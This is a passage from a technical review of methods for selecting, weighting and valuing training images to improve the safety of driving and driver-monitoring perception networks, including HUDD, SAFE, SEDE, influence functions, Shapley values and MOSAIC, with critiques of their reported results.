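In *Incorporating System-level Safety Requirements in Perception Models via Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Lane and colleagues (2024) use a detector to guide a simulated car, then score the drive with four rules that penalise collisions, following too closely, needless braking and failure to make progress. Their framework can rank the rules by importance, but they only add up the scores. If the detector produces a wrong box before a violation, they replace it with the correct box for training and weight the correction by the violations in the rest of the drive.

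This method trains the detector on what the simulated camera records, so it adds images, unlike a new loss on old images. The 20 rounds of five 10-second drives produced at most 10,000 images. Fan and colleagues compared three versions of the method, one rewarding accuracy, one rewarding obedience to the rules, and one rewarding both. They tested all three on a new map, in clear weather and in fog. Each collision added the square of the car's speed to the collision score.

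| Reward | Collision score, clear | Collision score, fog | Accuracy on objects ahead in the lane, clear | Accuracy on objects ahead in the lane, fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 42.8 | 303.6 | 54% | 25% |
| Rules | 25.1 | 47.4 | 84% | 63% |
| Both | 45.7 | 86.1 | 78% | 69% |

In clear weather, the detector trained only on the rules was better than the accuracy-trained one at recognising objects ahead in its lane but worse on all other objects (58% against 66%), as expected from training for safety. In fog, though, the rule-trained detector was also far better on the other objects (40% against 5%). The rules ignore those objects, so the accuracy-trained detector may just have turned out badly. Fan and colleagues report one score per version and condition, and don't measure how much it would vary if they repeated the training.

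### When reweighting is enough

Reweighting is much cheaper than collecting images, but it only works if the training set already covers the dangerous situations with enough different examples.

A team can get a rough idea of which remedy it needs by comparing the detector's miss rates on training images and new ones. If the detector misses 10% of critical pedestrians in both, it isn't learning enough from the examples it has, and higher weights, better labels or a larger network might help. If it misses 1% in training images and 10% in new ones, it needs more varied images.

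The kind of error matters too. The pendulum network can shift its estimates to the safe side without getting better at reading the images, so changing the loss was enough. The aircraft detector has to recognise a small, distant shape, and a higher penalty for missing the shape doesn't make it easier to recognise. This may be why changing the loss alone helped the detector so little, while changing the training images helped it a lot.

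### From the simulator to the road

A simulator can render an image of any state, but a team with real recordings has to find images that match the states it wants. To do that, it needs to know where the objects in each unlabelled candidate image are and how they are moving. Automatic tracking can provide this, except for objects the tracker missed, which may be the most valuable ones. Corso and colleagues also tested their detectors on images from the same simulator that produced the training data, so their results don't show how well the gains carry over to real cameras.

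#### The number of states

The aircraft calculation covers about 108,000 states and takes less than ten seconds. A street scene with ten road users, each described by four numbers that can each take 20 values, has about 10^52 states. Corso and colleagues suggest that neural networks could approximate the risk function for larger problems, but they leave this to future work.

Coarser states make the calculation easier but hide differences in how well the detector works. In a synthetic braking example from *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025), the chance of detecting an obstacle is 62% at 30 metres and 38% at 40 metres. A model that treats this range as one state uses a single detection probability for all of it.

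Cleaveland and colleagues replace that number with a range. They calculate a confidence interval from the test images in each state, then widen it by how much they estimate the detection probability changes across the state. In a simulated approach at 20 m/s from 50 metres away, the resulting bounds on the chance of stopping in time contained the observed value at every state size they tried. Without the widening, the bounds contained it only when the states were very small.

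Their aim is to verify a finished system, but the same ranges could also help a team choose images. The team could calculate the risk using the lowest detection probability consistent with its data, instead of picking a value of α.

#### Dependence on the controller

A team that changes its controller may have to choose its training images again. Cong and Luong (2026), in *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, ran the same detectors on driving images at low and higher resolution and compared the resulting decisions. Across several datasets and controllers, 34% to 62% of the changes in perception that affected the decision's score made it worse. The same change could help one controller and harm another. They prove that if two controllers rank the useful changes differently, no single ranking is best for both. The percentages don't apply to added training images, because these results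 concern resolution and single decisions. The dependence on the controller should still apply.

One of their examples contradicts the aircraft study's assumption that detecting an intruder never increases the risk of a collision. At the higher resolution, the detector finds a bus beside the car's path that it had missed before. The system wrongly estimates from the image that the bus is in the path, so the car brakes hard for no reason. The aircraft avoids this problem because the intruder reports its own position. In a car that relies on cameras, better detection may need to come with better distance estimates.

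#### Errors that persist

Corso and colleagues also assume that the perception system has no memory, which rules out the trackers that most vehicles use. Adding the time since the last detection to the state could fix this, but if that time can take 20 values, there would be 20 times as many states.

Their error model also treats each miss as independent once the state is known. In the invented example, a miss 15 seconds before the aircraft meet leads to a near collision only 1.7% of the time, because the detector has eight more chances. But if the intruder is invisible against a dark hillside for the rest of the approach, the detector will miss it all eight times. The weights for early images of intruders against dark hillsides are then too low, because the state includes the intruder's position but not the background. A higher α only partly corrects this, because it raises the weight of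 early images against every background.

A team can sometimes reduce the risk without retraining the detector. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) estimate which true states could have produced the detector's output and have the controller act on the most dangerous one. In simulations of cars keeping their lane and following the vehicle ahead, this prevented the safety violation in 33 of 45 scenarios where the original system had failed, and the corrected drives took only 2.8% longer on average. They suggest that the other 12 may have failed because the estimated set of states didn't always include the true one. The estimates come from a network trained on examples of the detector's errors, so this approach also needs data from the conditions in which the detector fails.

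## Grouping failures by cause and adding images that match

A team has to know the conditions in which a network fails before it can collect images of them. A test set gives only a list of wrong answers. Engineers who review thousands of them by hand will probably notice the common causes but may miss the rare ones. Researchers at the University of Luxembourg, working with the car-sensor supplier IEE, developed three methods, called HUDD, SAFE and SEDE, that automatically group the wrong answers and then find or generate similar images for training.

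Most of the networks tested analyze images of the driver instead of the road. They estimate where the driver is looking or whether the driver's eyes are closed, and another part of the car can use these estimates to warn a driver who is distracted or falling asleep.

### Grouping errors by what drove them

Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2020), in *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning*, introduced HUDD. It needs a trained network, a labelled test set and a candidate pool of unlabelled images. For each test image that the network gets wrong, HUDD calculates how much each artificial neuron contributed to the answer. It starts at the output and works backwards, dividing each neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed it:

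relevance of neuron i = sum over the neurons k that it feeds of (z_ik / sum of z over all neurons feeding k) × relevance of k

In the simplest type of layer, z_ik is the activation of neuron i times the weight of its connection to k, with negative weights left out. If a neuron has a relevance of 0.8 and its two inputs contribute 3 and 1, they receive 0.6 and 0.2. The relevances of all the neurons in a layer form a heatmap. HUDD then works as follows:

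1. It measures the distance between every two errors by comparing their heatmaps, number by number.
2. It treats each error as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union adds the least internal spread. It picks the number of clusters beyond which further splitting barely makes them tighter.
3. It does this for each layer of the network and keeps the layer that gives the tightest clusters.
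4. It assigns each pool image to the cluster that contains the most similar error, closest images first, until the cluster's quota is full.
5. Engineers label the chosen images, and HUDD copies some of them at random until all clusters are the same size.
6. The network trains again, starting from its current weights, on the old training set plus the new images.

HUDD's formula for how many images to pick for each cluster simplifies to 0.3 times the number of test errors in that cluster. The gaze network made 5,371 errors on the test set, so HUDD picked about 1,600 images from a pool of 72,500.

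Engineers can also look at a few images from each cluster to work out the cause. HUDD formed 16 clusters for gaze, so looking at five images from each takes 80 images instead of 5,371. In some clusters, the pupil was barely visible. In others, the eye was looking almost along the border between two of the eight gaze directions that the network can output. One cluster contained eyes looking straight ahead, which is not one of the eight directions. More images won't fix that error, because the network needs a ninth output for looking straight ahead.

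### Grouping errors by appearance

HUDD needs access to the network's internals, which a company that buys a finished network may not have. *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2022) proposes a replacement, SAFE, that needs only the images the network got wrong. SAFE passes them through VGG16, an older network trained on a large collection of general photographs, which turns each image into 512 numbers. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, then compresses these to 256.

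SAFE then looks for regions where many errors lie close together. An error is a core point if a minimum number of other errors lie within a set distance of it. SAFE chooses the minimum and the distance automatically, and in the head-pose example the minimum was nine. Neighbouring core points form one cluster, which can have any shape, and SAFE treats errors that are not near any core point as noise. To choose new images, SAFE assigns each pool image to the nearest core point and takes the closest ones from each cluster.

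This takes much less time and space than HUDD. For gaze, extracting the features took 3 minutes and 74 megabytes, while computing HUDD's heatmaps took 65 minutes and about 79 gigabytes.

But the VGG16 features describe what an image looks like, and errors that look alike can have different causes. The problem is smaller in these tests because every image shows only a face, an eye or a traffic sign. In a street scene, SAFE might put two missed pedestrians in different clusters because one was walking past trees and the other past shops. Attaoui and colleagues acknowledge that cropped images may have made the task easier.

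SAFE's treatment of noise is a more serious problem for safety. A cause that produced only three or four errors in the test set may never form a cluster, in which case SAFE won't select more images of it. Attaoui and colleagues expect this to affect only sparse regions, but a rare and deadly kind of scene would probably lie in one.

### Whether the clusters match real causes

For images made in a simulator, the researchers knew the exact settings, such as the angle of the head and how far the eye was open. They listed values at which they expected errors, such as the borders between gaze directions. They counted a cluster as explained if one of the settings varied less than half as much within the cluster as among all errors, and if that setting's average in the cluster was near one of the listed values.

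| Network | Clusters explained, HUDD | Clusters explained, SAFE | Expected causes found, HUDD | Expected causes found, SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 86% | 86% | 71% | 92% |
| Eyes open or closed | 57% | 100% | 50% | 64% |
| Head pose | 88% | 90% | 60% | 80% |

The SAFE figures are medians of ten runs with different training and test images, while HUDD ran only once because it is so slow.

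The clusters recover most of the causes that experts already suspected, but the list contains only suspected causes, so these results can't show how many others the methods missed. HUDD found at least one cause that wasn't on the list. In two of its head-pose clusters, the people had visible white teeth, which no training image showed.

Engineers also have to recognise the cause when they see the cluster. Attaoui and colleagues gave 19 doctoral students images from SAFE's clusters and asked them to pick the common feature from a list. With five images per cluster, 89% chose correctly, compared with 74% with fifteen. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the study found no sign that seeing more than five images helps.

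### Gains after retraining

Fahmy and colleagues compared HUDD with two baselines that ignore the causes of failures. Both baselines label as many images as HUDD does, chosen at random from the pool. One then trains on all of these images, and the other trains only on those the network got wrong. For both, the researchers repeated images until the added set was as large as HUDD's. They ran every method ten times. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for HUDD and for the better baseline on each network.

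| Network | Accuracy before | Images chosen, HUDD / SAFE | Better baseline | HUDD | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 95.95% | 1,615 / 1,648 | −0.15 | +0.28 | +0.79 |
| Eyes open or closed | 88.03% | 160 / 153 | +4.30 | +6.38 | +8.26 |
| Head pose | 44.07% | 481 / 438 | +22.66 | +24.06 | +25.51 |
| Facial landmarks | 44.99% | 502 / 659 | +28.84 | +30.24 | +34.18 |
| Traffic signs | 81.65% | 704 / 597 | +11.08 | +11.38 | +11.82 |
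| Eyeglasses | 84.12% | 258 / 212 | +12.55 | +12.92 | +13.02 |

The landmark network marks 27 points on the face, and an answer counts as correct if the points are off by less than four pixels on average. The traffic-sign and eyeglasses networks use real photographs, and the other four use simulated ones. Attaoui and colleagues report slightly larger gains for SAFE in their text, 26.16 on head pose and 13.18 on eyeglasses, but these gains don't match the accuracies in their table.

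HUDD's gains range from 0.28 to 30.24 points, but most of that comes from retraining with more images, regardless of which ones. HUDD beats the better baseline by 0.30 to 2.08 points. SAFE's lead is larger, at 0.5 to 5.3 points, but its largest lead was on facial landmarks, where it also used 31% more images than the others. For landmarks and eyeglasses, a HUDD run beat a run with random images only about 60% of the time.

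HUDD also did better on eyeglasses than MODE, an earlier method for choosing training images, with a final accuracy of 97% against 89%. But choosing images at random gave 96.7%, so most of the gap between HUDD and MODE must come from other differences between the two experiments.

#### How much the choice of images mattered

The head-pose experiment casts further doubt on how much the new images contributed. In the baseline that keeps only errors, the network got about 13 of the 481 random images wrong. The researchers repeated those 13 about 55 times each, and accuracy still rose by 22.66 points, or 94% of HUDD's gain. So few new images probably didn't teach the network that much. A large part of the gain may come from training for longer. Retraining a network on the old images alone would have shown how large a part, but the study didn't do this.

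The same 13 errors also conflict with an assumption behind HUDD's quota, that the network errs about as often on the pool as on the test set. The network got 56% of the head-pose test images wrong but only about 3% of the random pool images. At that rate, the pool of 4,700 images held about 124 errors. Even if HUDD found all of them, the network already correctly classified about 357 of the 481 images HUDD chose.

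Grouping the errors correctly may not matter much for accuracy. HUDD sorted the eyeglasses errors into 14 clusters and SAFE usually sorted them into two, but the final accuracies differ by only 0.1 points.

Both methods also have an advantage over the baselines because they choose images using errors from the same test set later used to score the network. Attaoui and colleagues leave out images whose cause of error doesn't appear in the test set, reasoning that these images won't raise the test score. A fairer comparison would use half of the test set to form the clusters and the other half to score the network.

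#### Why gaze accuracy fell with random images

On the gaze task, both baselines lowered the network's accuracy, by 0.18 and 0.15 percentage points, or about 240 and 200 extra errors among 132,630 test images. Fahmy and colleagues conclude that retraining without regard to causes can waste labelling effort.

One possible reason is that more images can't fix some of the clusters. When an eye looks straight ahead, the simulator still assigns it one of the eight directions, so the label is close to arbitrary. The baseline that keeps only errors repeated each of its images about 27 times, and many of those images probably had such labels. That can't be the whole explanation, because HUDD also repeated such images and still gained slightly. A team could avoid the problem by inspecting the clusters before retraining and leaving out those whose labels make no sense.

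### Stating the cause as a rule

With HUDD and SAFE, engineers have to recognise what the images in a cluster have in common. An engineer may see that all the heads are turned to the left but miss that the light also comes from one side. *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduces SEDE, which expresses the cause as a rule about simulator settings.

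SEDE starts from HUDD's clusters of errors on real photographs. For each cluster, it runs three searches in the simulator with genetic algorithms, which repeatedly combine and alter the best settings found so far:

- The first search looks for 25 varied images that belong to the cluster, judging by their heatmaps.
- The next search looks for a similar image near each of these that the network gets wrong.
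- The last search looks for an image near each wrong one that the network gets right.

A program then learns which settings separate the wrong images from the right ones. Pairs of similar images help it to place the boundary precisely. In one example for head pose, it produced this list, in which the first line that applies gives the answer:

- head turned sideways by more than 50.34 degrees: error
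- head turned by less than 13.34 degrees: correct
- head tilted by more than 60 degrees and turned by more than 30: error
- head tilted by 60 degrees or less: correct
- anything else: error

This list leaves out any feature shared by the images the system got right and the ones it got wrong. Such a feature may still be part of the cause, as looking up might be if every image shows a person looking up, so SEDE adds the range of each missing setting to the rule. It then uses the rules to generate new training images, which the simulator labels automatically.

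Fahmy and colleagues tested SEDE on two head-pose networks and one facial-landmark network. Accuracy was up to 80% lower in the regions that the rules describe, which is good evidence that the rules identify real weaknesses. Retraining raised accuracy by up to 18 percentage points. But all the real photographs used to test head pose show one person, so the gain for other drivers could be quite different. SEDE also repeats the retraining several times and keeps the best network. If a team picks that network by its score on the test set, the gain will look larger than it is.

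The simulator limits which causes SEDE can describe. SEDE found suitable images for 27 of the 31 clusters. In one of those 27 it then found no errors, possibly because the cause was jewellery, which the simulator can't draw. The searches are also slow, taking about 80 hours in total with the simpler simulator and 400 with the more detailed one.

If there is no good simulator, a vision-language model, which can describe pictures in words, might be able to identify what the images in a cluster have in common. A team would still need to test the description as SEDE tests its rules, by collecting images that fit it and checking whether the network fails on them more often.

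### From the number of errors to the harm they do

All three papers call an image unsafe if the network gets it wrong, and they judge retraining by accuracy. Their results therefore show that a team can repair errors with at least slightly fewer labels, but not that the repaired system would prevent more accidents.

In gaze detection, mistaking a glance at the top left for one at the top centre counts as one error, and so does mistaking eyes on a phone in the driver's lap for eyes on the road. In the eye-state network, classifying an open eye as closed may cause a false alarm, while classifying a closed eye as open may leave a sleeping driver without a warning. An accuracy gain of 8 points could come mostly from fewer false alarms. How long an error lasts also matters, since a system that warns only after the eyes have been closed for a second or two can tolerate an error in a single image.

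In HUDD, engineers inspect the clusters for hazards, but their findings don't affect which images the network trains on. The copying step then gives every cluster equal weight. This helps address failures with rare causes, but it has the same flaw as the class balancing that Sämann and colleagues criticised, because a rare cause can be harmless.

#### Weighting each cluster by its harm

A team could close this gap by changing the quotas. The expected harm from one cause of error is

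harm = e · m · h

where e is how often the condition occurs in real driving, m is the share of those occasions on which the network errs, and h is the average harm of one such error, given what the rest of the car does with it. A criticality score or, better, the risk function of Corso and colleagues could supply h. The clusters in turn supply information about how often the network fails, which the sampling weights of Corso and colleagues leave out.

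The table gives an invented example with 1,000 test errors and enough money to label 300 images. It assumes that the errors are as common in the test set as on the road, so the number of errors stands for e · m. The last column divides the 300 images in proportion to total harm.

| Cause of error | Test errors | Harm per error | Total harm | Images, HUDD's quota | Images, by harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
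| Gaze on the border between two upward directions | 700 | 0.01 | 7 | 210 | 7 |
| Eyelid over part of the pupil | 250 | 0.2 | 50 | 75 | 49 |
| Head turned away, eyes in shadow | 50 | 5 | 250 | 15 | 244 |

HUDD would label 15 images of the most harmful cause and copy them until there were 210. The copies give those 15 faces more weight in training but add no new faces. The quota by harm would provide 244 different images, if the pool has that many.

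Dividing the labels in proportion to harm is still a rough rule. The 244th image of a shaded face will probably improve the network less than the tenth, so at some point the next label would prevent more harm in another cluster. Ideally, the quotas should depend on how much each added image reduces harm, which a team can estimate by retraining with a few different numbers of added images. Harm can also vary widely within a cluster, because HUDD and SAFE group errors by cause or appearance, not by consequence. A cluster of pedestrians missed at dusk might include one in the car's lane and fifty on the pavement.

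None of the three papers weights its clusters by harm. In training their detector, Fan and colleagues do weight the correction of each error by the rule violations that follow, but they don't group the errors by cause.

The hardest number to obtain may be e. The gaze simulator draws head angles evenly from a fixed range, so the share of test images with a turned head is not evidence of how often drivers turn their heads. Fahmy and colleagues suggest using SEDE's rules to estimate how likely drivers are to meet a dangerous condition. For example, a team could count the moments in recordings from real cars when the driver's head is turned by more than 50 degrees. It would need to measure the angle with something other than the network under test, because the network is least reliable in those moments.

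## Estimating the safety value of images before training on them

Training the system once with an image and once without it is the surest way to measure how much that image reduces harm. A candidate pool may hold millions of images, so a team can make this comparison only for a few large batches. Several methods estimate an image's value with a fraction of the computation. Researchers developed nearly all of them to improve average performance, but some can estimate safety value if the team changes the score these methods start from.

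### Uncertainty and variety

In active learning, a team uses its current network to choose which images people should label next. It trains the network on a small labelled set, scores every unlabelled image, labels the highest-scoring ones and retrains. Most scoring rules measure either uncertainty or variety.

An uncertainty rule picks the images on which the network is least sure of its answer. The usual measure is entropy:

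entropy = − sum over possible answers of p × log p

where p is the probability that the network gives to an answer. Entropy is 0 when the network is certain and highest when all answers are equally likely.

A variety rule picks images unlike those the team already has. The best-known one, Coreset, measures the distance between images using the network's activations for each image. At each step, it adds the pool image that is furthest from its nearest neighbour in the training set.

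Both rules favour images that the network is likely to learn from, whether or not what it learns matters for safety. Suppose a detector gives a 50% probability that a shape on a distant pavement is a pedestrian (entropy 0.69), but only 2% for a real pedestrian in the car's lane (entropy 0.10). An uncertainty rule would send the distant shape to the annotators first, although missing the pedestrian in the lane is far more dangerous. A variety rule might pick the pedestrian in the lane if she looked unusual, but it would rank an unusual billboard just as high.

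*HeAL3D* (Rivera, Prabhakaran and Lienkamp, 2025) measures uncertainty by running a lidar detector on a scan twice, the second time with the scan turned by 180 degrees. The two sets of boxes should match once the second set is turned back. To compare them, the method replaces each box with a bell-shaped probability distribution, whose width depends on the object's size and on either its distance or the number of laser points on it. It adds up the distributions for each class and compares the sums from the two scans with the formula that PKL uses to compare two plans. A scan's score is the average over classes, and annotators label the 100 highest-scoring scans in each round.

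On the KITTI driving dataset, the detector reached the same mAP with 24% of the training samples as with all of them. This is a good result for accuracy but weak evidence of safety. If the detector misses a pedestrian in both scans, it draws no box for her in either, so she adds nothing to the score.

*Active Learning from Scene Embeddings for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports both collisions and accuracy, measured open-loop, for a driving model trained on parts of nuScenes. The table shows the results with 30% of the training data and with all of it.

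| Choice of training data | Average path error | Collision rate | Collision rate by day | Collision rate at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.78 m | 0.37% | 0.26% | 1.25% |
| Coreset | 0.73 m | 0.54% | 0.57% | 0.27% |
| Jiang and colleagues' method | 0.61 m | 0.21% | 0.20% | 0.30% |
| All data | 0.70 m | 0.25% | 0.27% | 0.14% |

Coreset had a smaller path error than random choice but more collisions. Its collision rate was much lower than random choice's at night and about twice as high by day, perhaps because it chose more of the rare night scenes and therefore fewer ordinary ones. The evidence is weak because the overall difference amounts to about ten paths in a test set of about 6,000 labelled moments, and some of those paths may come from the same scene. With 20% of the data, Coreset had fewer collisions than random choice.

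Jiang and colleagues' method begins with a batch balanced by light, weather, acceleration and turning. It then adds clips in which the surroundings change most from one frame to the next, and keeps the longest stretch with an object within 5 metres. Most of the safety gain seems to come from the balancing, since a version without the later steps had a collision rate of 0.23%. The 5-metre limit is a poor guide to braking, because a car at 50 km/h has to detect an obstacle from much farther away to stop in time.

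Active learning can also use a direct estimate of risk. In *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026), a driving model predicts the danger over the next few moments, and an expert takes over when the prediction passes a threshold. This concentrates the expert's demonstrations on dangerous situations. But a model that hasn't detected a pedestrian will probably predict little danger, so this approach may miss the same confident errors that entropy misses.

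### Predicting the effect of one image

An influence function estimates how adding an example to the training set would change a trained network, without retraining it. Training adjusts the network's parameters until the average loss over its n examples is as low as possible. Each example pushes the parameters in the direction that lowers its own loss, and at the minimum these pushes cancel out. A new example z adds a push that lowers ℓ(z), its own loss, so the parameters move until the combined push from the old examples cancels the new one.

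Let ∇ℓ(z) be the gradient of the new example's loss, a list of numbers that gives how fast the loss rises with each parameter. Let H be the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describes how strongly the old examples resist a move in each direction. The parameters then shift by about −(1/n)·H⁻¹·∇ℓ(z). Multiplying this shift by the gradient of a validation loss R, measured on images held back from training, gives the effect on that loss:

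change in R ≈ −(1/n) · ∇R · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(z)

*TUCO* (2026), which uses the formula to choose demonstrations for training robots, lists two conditions. The training loss must have continuous second derivatives, and H must have an inverse.

If R is the ordinary validation loss, the formula estimates accuracy value. To estimate safety value, a team can weight each validation object by its criticality κ:

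R = sum of κ × loss on each object / sum of κ

The weights could also come from the risk function of Corso and colleagues. A count of collisions would not work, because a tiny change in the parameters usually leaves the count unchanged, so its gradient is usually zero.

Suppose a network has only two parameters and H is the identity matrix, so it drops out of the formula. The gradient of the ordinary loss is (1, 0), and the gradient of the safety-weighted loss is (0.2, 1). The table leaves out the factor −1/n, so a positive score means the image lowers the loss.

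| Image | Its gradient | Score for accuracy | Score for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0.1) | 2 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 2 | 2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.5 |
| B | (0.3, 1.5) | 0.3 | 1.56 |
| C | (2, −1) | 2 | −0.6 |

A and C tie for first on accuracy, although C would make the system less safe. B hardly improves accuracy but has three times A's safety score.

The scores depend heavily on H. If the old examples resist a change in the second parameter ten times as strongly, the safety scores become 0.41 for A, 0.21 for B and 0.30 for C. B falls from first to last, and C is no longer harmful. Any practical method has to approximate H, because it is too large to compute exactly for a real detector. The smallest detector in *STELLAR* has 25 million parameters, so its H has 625 trillion entries.

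#### Large batches and missing labels

The formula is least reliable for large batches. For example, a model estimates a single number, the average of 1,000 measurements, and the team adds ten measurements that are each 1 metre above that average. The formula predicts that the estimate will rise by 1 centimetre, and the true rise is 0.99 centimetres. If the team instead adds 1,000 such measurements, the formula predicts a rise of 1 metre, but the true rise is 50 centimetres. The formula adds up the images' individual effects, so a thousand nearly identical frames of one cyclist would each keep the same high score.

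More fundamentally, influence functions need an image's gradient, which depends on a label that pool images don't have yet. Using the network's own answer as the label fails for the most dangerous errors. For the pedestrian that the network gave a probability of 2%, the correct label pushes the output for "pedestrian" up with a strength of 0.98, while the network's answer, "no pedestrian", pushes it down with a strength of 0.02. Weighted by the network's probabilities, the two pushes cancel exactly. Influence functions are therefore better suited to images that already have labels, for example when a team decides which old images to repeat or remove.

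#### From validation loss to behaviour

A validation loss, even a weighted one, is an open-loop measure, so it doesn't capture the consequences of the system's actions. *CUPID* (2025), a method for robots that learn from demonstrations, instead uses the expected return, which is the average total reward the robot collects when it acts. It estimates how each demonstration changes the robot's actions during test runs, and uses this to estimate the effect on the return. *ATHENA* (2026) applies the same principle to larger robot models that also take instructions in words. *IF-CPS* (2026) includes safety attribution among the uses of influence functions for machines controlled by software.

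A team could adapt this to driving by setting the return to −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. But if 1% of simulated runs end in a collision, 1,000 runs provide only ten collisions, and the estimate would depend mostly on the details of those ten.

### Valuing images by their contribution to a set

The simplest way to value an image without gradients is to leave it out, retrain, and measure how much worse the system gets. This undervalues images that resemble each other. Suppose two images both show a cyclist at night. Training on either one cuts expected harm by 6 units, and training on both cuts it by the same amount. Leaving out either one changes nothing because the other is still there, so both get a value of 0. If a team then deletes both, expected harm rises by 6 units.

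The Shapley value, from game theory, avoids this by averaging over every order in which the images could join the training set:

value of z = average over all orders of V(S + z) − V(S)

Here S is the set of images that come before z in the order, and V is the system's score after training on a set. A1 adds 6 in the half of the orders where it comes before A2 and nothing in the other half, so its value is 3. A2 and B also have values of 3, and the three values add up to the total benefit of 9.

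But a fair division of credit is not a good rule for choosing images. All three images have the same value, so the values don't distinguish A1 and B, which together cut harm by 9, from A1 and A2, which cut it by only 6. *A case for data valuation transparency via DValCards* (Naggita and LaChance, 2025) cites earlier work that found choosing data by Shapley value may be no better than choosing at random unless the score V meets certain conditions.

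The calculation also takes a lot of computation. Twenty images have about a million subsets, and each subset needs its own training run. Practical methods sample some of the orders or use shortcuts in training, but they are still slow. In one example from Naggita and LaChance, valuing 1,600 handwritten digits took about 24 hours on a laptop, even though each digit consisted of only six numbers and the model was simple. A team with a large detector could value batches instead of single images, but even ten batches have 1,024 subsets.

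#### Unstable scores and undervalued groups

Naggita and LaChance tested how stable such values are on nine tabular datasets. They removed some of the entries, filled the gaps with twelve standard methods, and recalculated the values each time. In one case, the rank correlation between the values calculated after two different filling methods was only 0.32, which means that about a third of all pairs of examples swapped order. Their experiments didn't include images, but image datasets also require routine choices, such as how to crop and resize. A team should check whether those choices change its values.

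Rare groups often received low values. In a dataset of climate simulations, 8.7% of the simulations had failed. Two Shapley methods gave lower values to the failures, so discarding low-valued examples made the failures even rarer. Across all the datasets, removing the 20% of examples with the lowest values usually made the classes less balanced.

This is expected when V is accuracy, since a rare class contributes little to the average. A version that calculates the value class by class reduced the difference between successes and failures. For a driving system, V could be the fall in expected harm, which would give rare scenes more value if training on them prevents severe accidents. The values would still be unstable, though, and might be more so, because harm depends on a few errors.

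#### Similarity to a chosen set

*SAVA* (Kessler, Le and Nguyen, 2025) values data without training a network on it. It calculates the smallest total distance the training examples would have to move to match a clean validation set, counting differences in both content and label. An example gets a good score if giving it more weight would shorten that distance. An earlier version of the method needed at least 74 gigabytes of memory for 100,000 examples and 7,450 gigabytes for a million, so *SAVA* splits the data into batches.

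An image's score here depends on how similar it is to the validation set. If a team fills that set with critical scenes, images of people near the car's path will score well and ordinary motorway images will score badly. But similarity doesn't show whether more such images would improve the network. A detector that already recognises every pedestrian on a zebra crossing in daylight gains nothing from more images of that scene. Scores based on the network's loss do show which images it handles poorly, but Kessler and colleagues warn that they can also favour images with wrong labels.

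### Forecasting the gain from each type of scene

MOSAIC, the selection method of Dimlioglu and colleagues, measures how much a few hundred clips of one type improve the system and extrapolates from there. They tested it on an end-to-end driving model. The method has four steps:

1. It divides the pool into clusters, for example by city or by the content of automatic captions.
2. It ranks the clips within each cluster.
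3. It adds a small number of clips from one cluster at a time, trains the existing model a little further, and measures the gain in the driving score.
4. It fits a curve to the gains from each cluster, then repeatedly adds a clip from the cluster whose next clip promises the largest gain.

The curve is

gain from n clips = a · (1 − e^(−n/τ))

where a is the most that the cluster can ever contribute and τ says how slowly the gain levels off. Suppose city streets have a = 2 and τ = 200, and country roads have a = 4 and τ = 2,000. The first clip of city streets adds about a/τ = 0.01 points and the first clip of country roads adds 0.002. MOSAIC therefore starts with city streets, although country roads can contribute twice as much in the end. The gain from the next city clip shrinks as 0.01 · e^(−n/200), and it reaches 0.002 after 200 · log 5, or about 322 clips. From then on, the method takes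 about ten country clips for every city clip.

With a budget of 1,000 clips, it takes about 383 from city streets and 617 from country roads.

| City clips | Country clips | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 1.99 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 1.57 |
| 500 | 500 | 2.72 |
| 383 | 617 | 2.77 |

In this example, using both clusters matters much more than finding the exact proportions.

The fitted curve can be far off. Dimlioglu and colleagues determine its two unknowns from two pilot runs per cluster, with 200 and 400 clips in one experiment. The curve passes exactly through both points, so no measurement is left to check it. If the gains are 2.0 and 3.2 points, the fitted limit a is 5. If the second gain is 3.6 instead, the limit is 10. Differences of 0.4 points between training runs are common in their results.

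The method also assumes that the total gain is the sum of the clusters' gains. In one experiment, it predicted that 800 clips would raise the score from 84.0 to 90.6, but the actual score was 89.1. Some of that error may come from the fitted curves and some from overlap between clusters.

#### What MOSAIC improved

The target is a driving score with nine parts. The score is the product of four of them: avoiding at-fault collisions, staying on the drivable area, driving in the right direction and obeying traffic lights, multiplied by a weighted average of the other five. In that average, progress and time to collision have a weight of 5 each, while lane keeping and two measures of comfort have a weight of 2 each.

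In the larger experiment, the model started with 1,000 ten-second clips and the pool held 31,539 more from Boston, Pittsburgh, Singapore and Las Vegas. The table shows the scores after each method added 4,000 clips. Higher is better in every column.

| Choice of clips | Whole score | Collisions | Drivable area | Time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 72.00 | 94.05 | 83.90 | 92.95 |
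| Random | 80.38 | 96.32 | 90.53 | 95.66 |
| Uncertainty | 73.46 | 94.67 | 85.11 | 93.72 |
| Coreset | 83.63 | 97.11 | 92.93 | 96.42 |
| MOSAIC | 84.25 | 96.97 | 93.59 | 96.18 |

MOSAIC had the best overall score, but Coreset did slightly better on collisions and time to collision. Those two differences are too small to count as evidence, since each figure averages only two training runs. MOSAIC's lead comes mainly from keeping the car within the drivable area, where the model had the most room to improve. Once MOSAIC had gained most of what it could from the Boston and Singapore clips, it took nearly all the clips from Pittsburgh, whose roads are suburban and winding.

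A second experiment used a pool from which the dataset's makers had filtered out trivial scenes. MOSAIC had the best collision score at all six budgets. With 1,600 added clips, it scored 98.04, compared with 97.50 for Coreset and 97.17 for random choice. Choosing clips for a target that mixes safety with other aims can therefore still improve safety.

The pilot runs take computing time, so MOSAIC is not the best method for a small budget. At the largest budget in the first experiment, it reached the same score with 57% less computing time than random selection and 16% less than Coreset.

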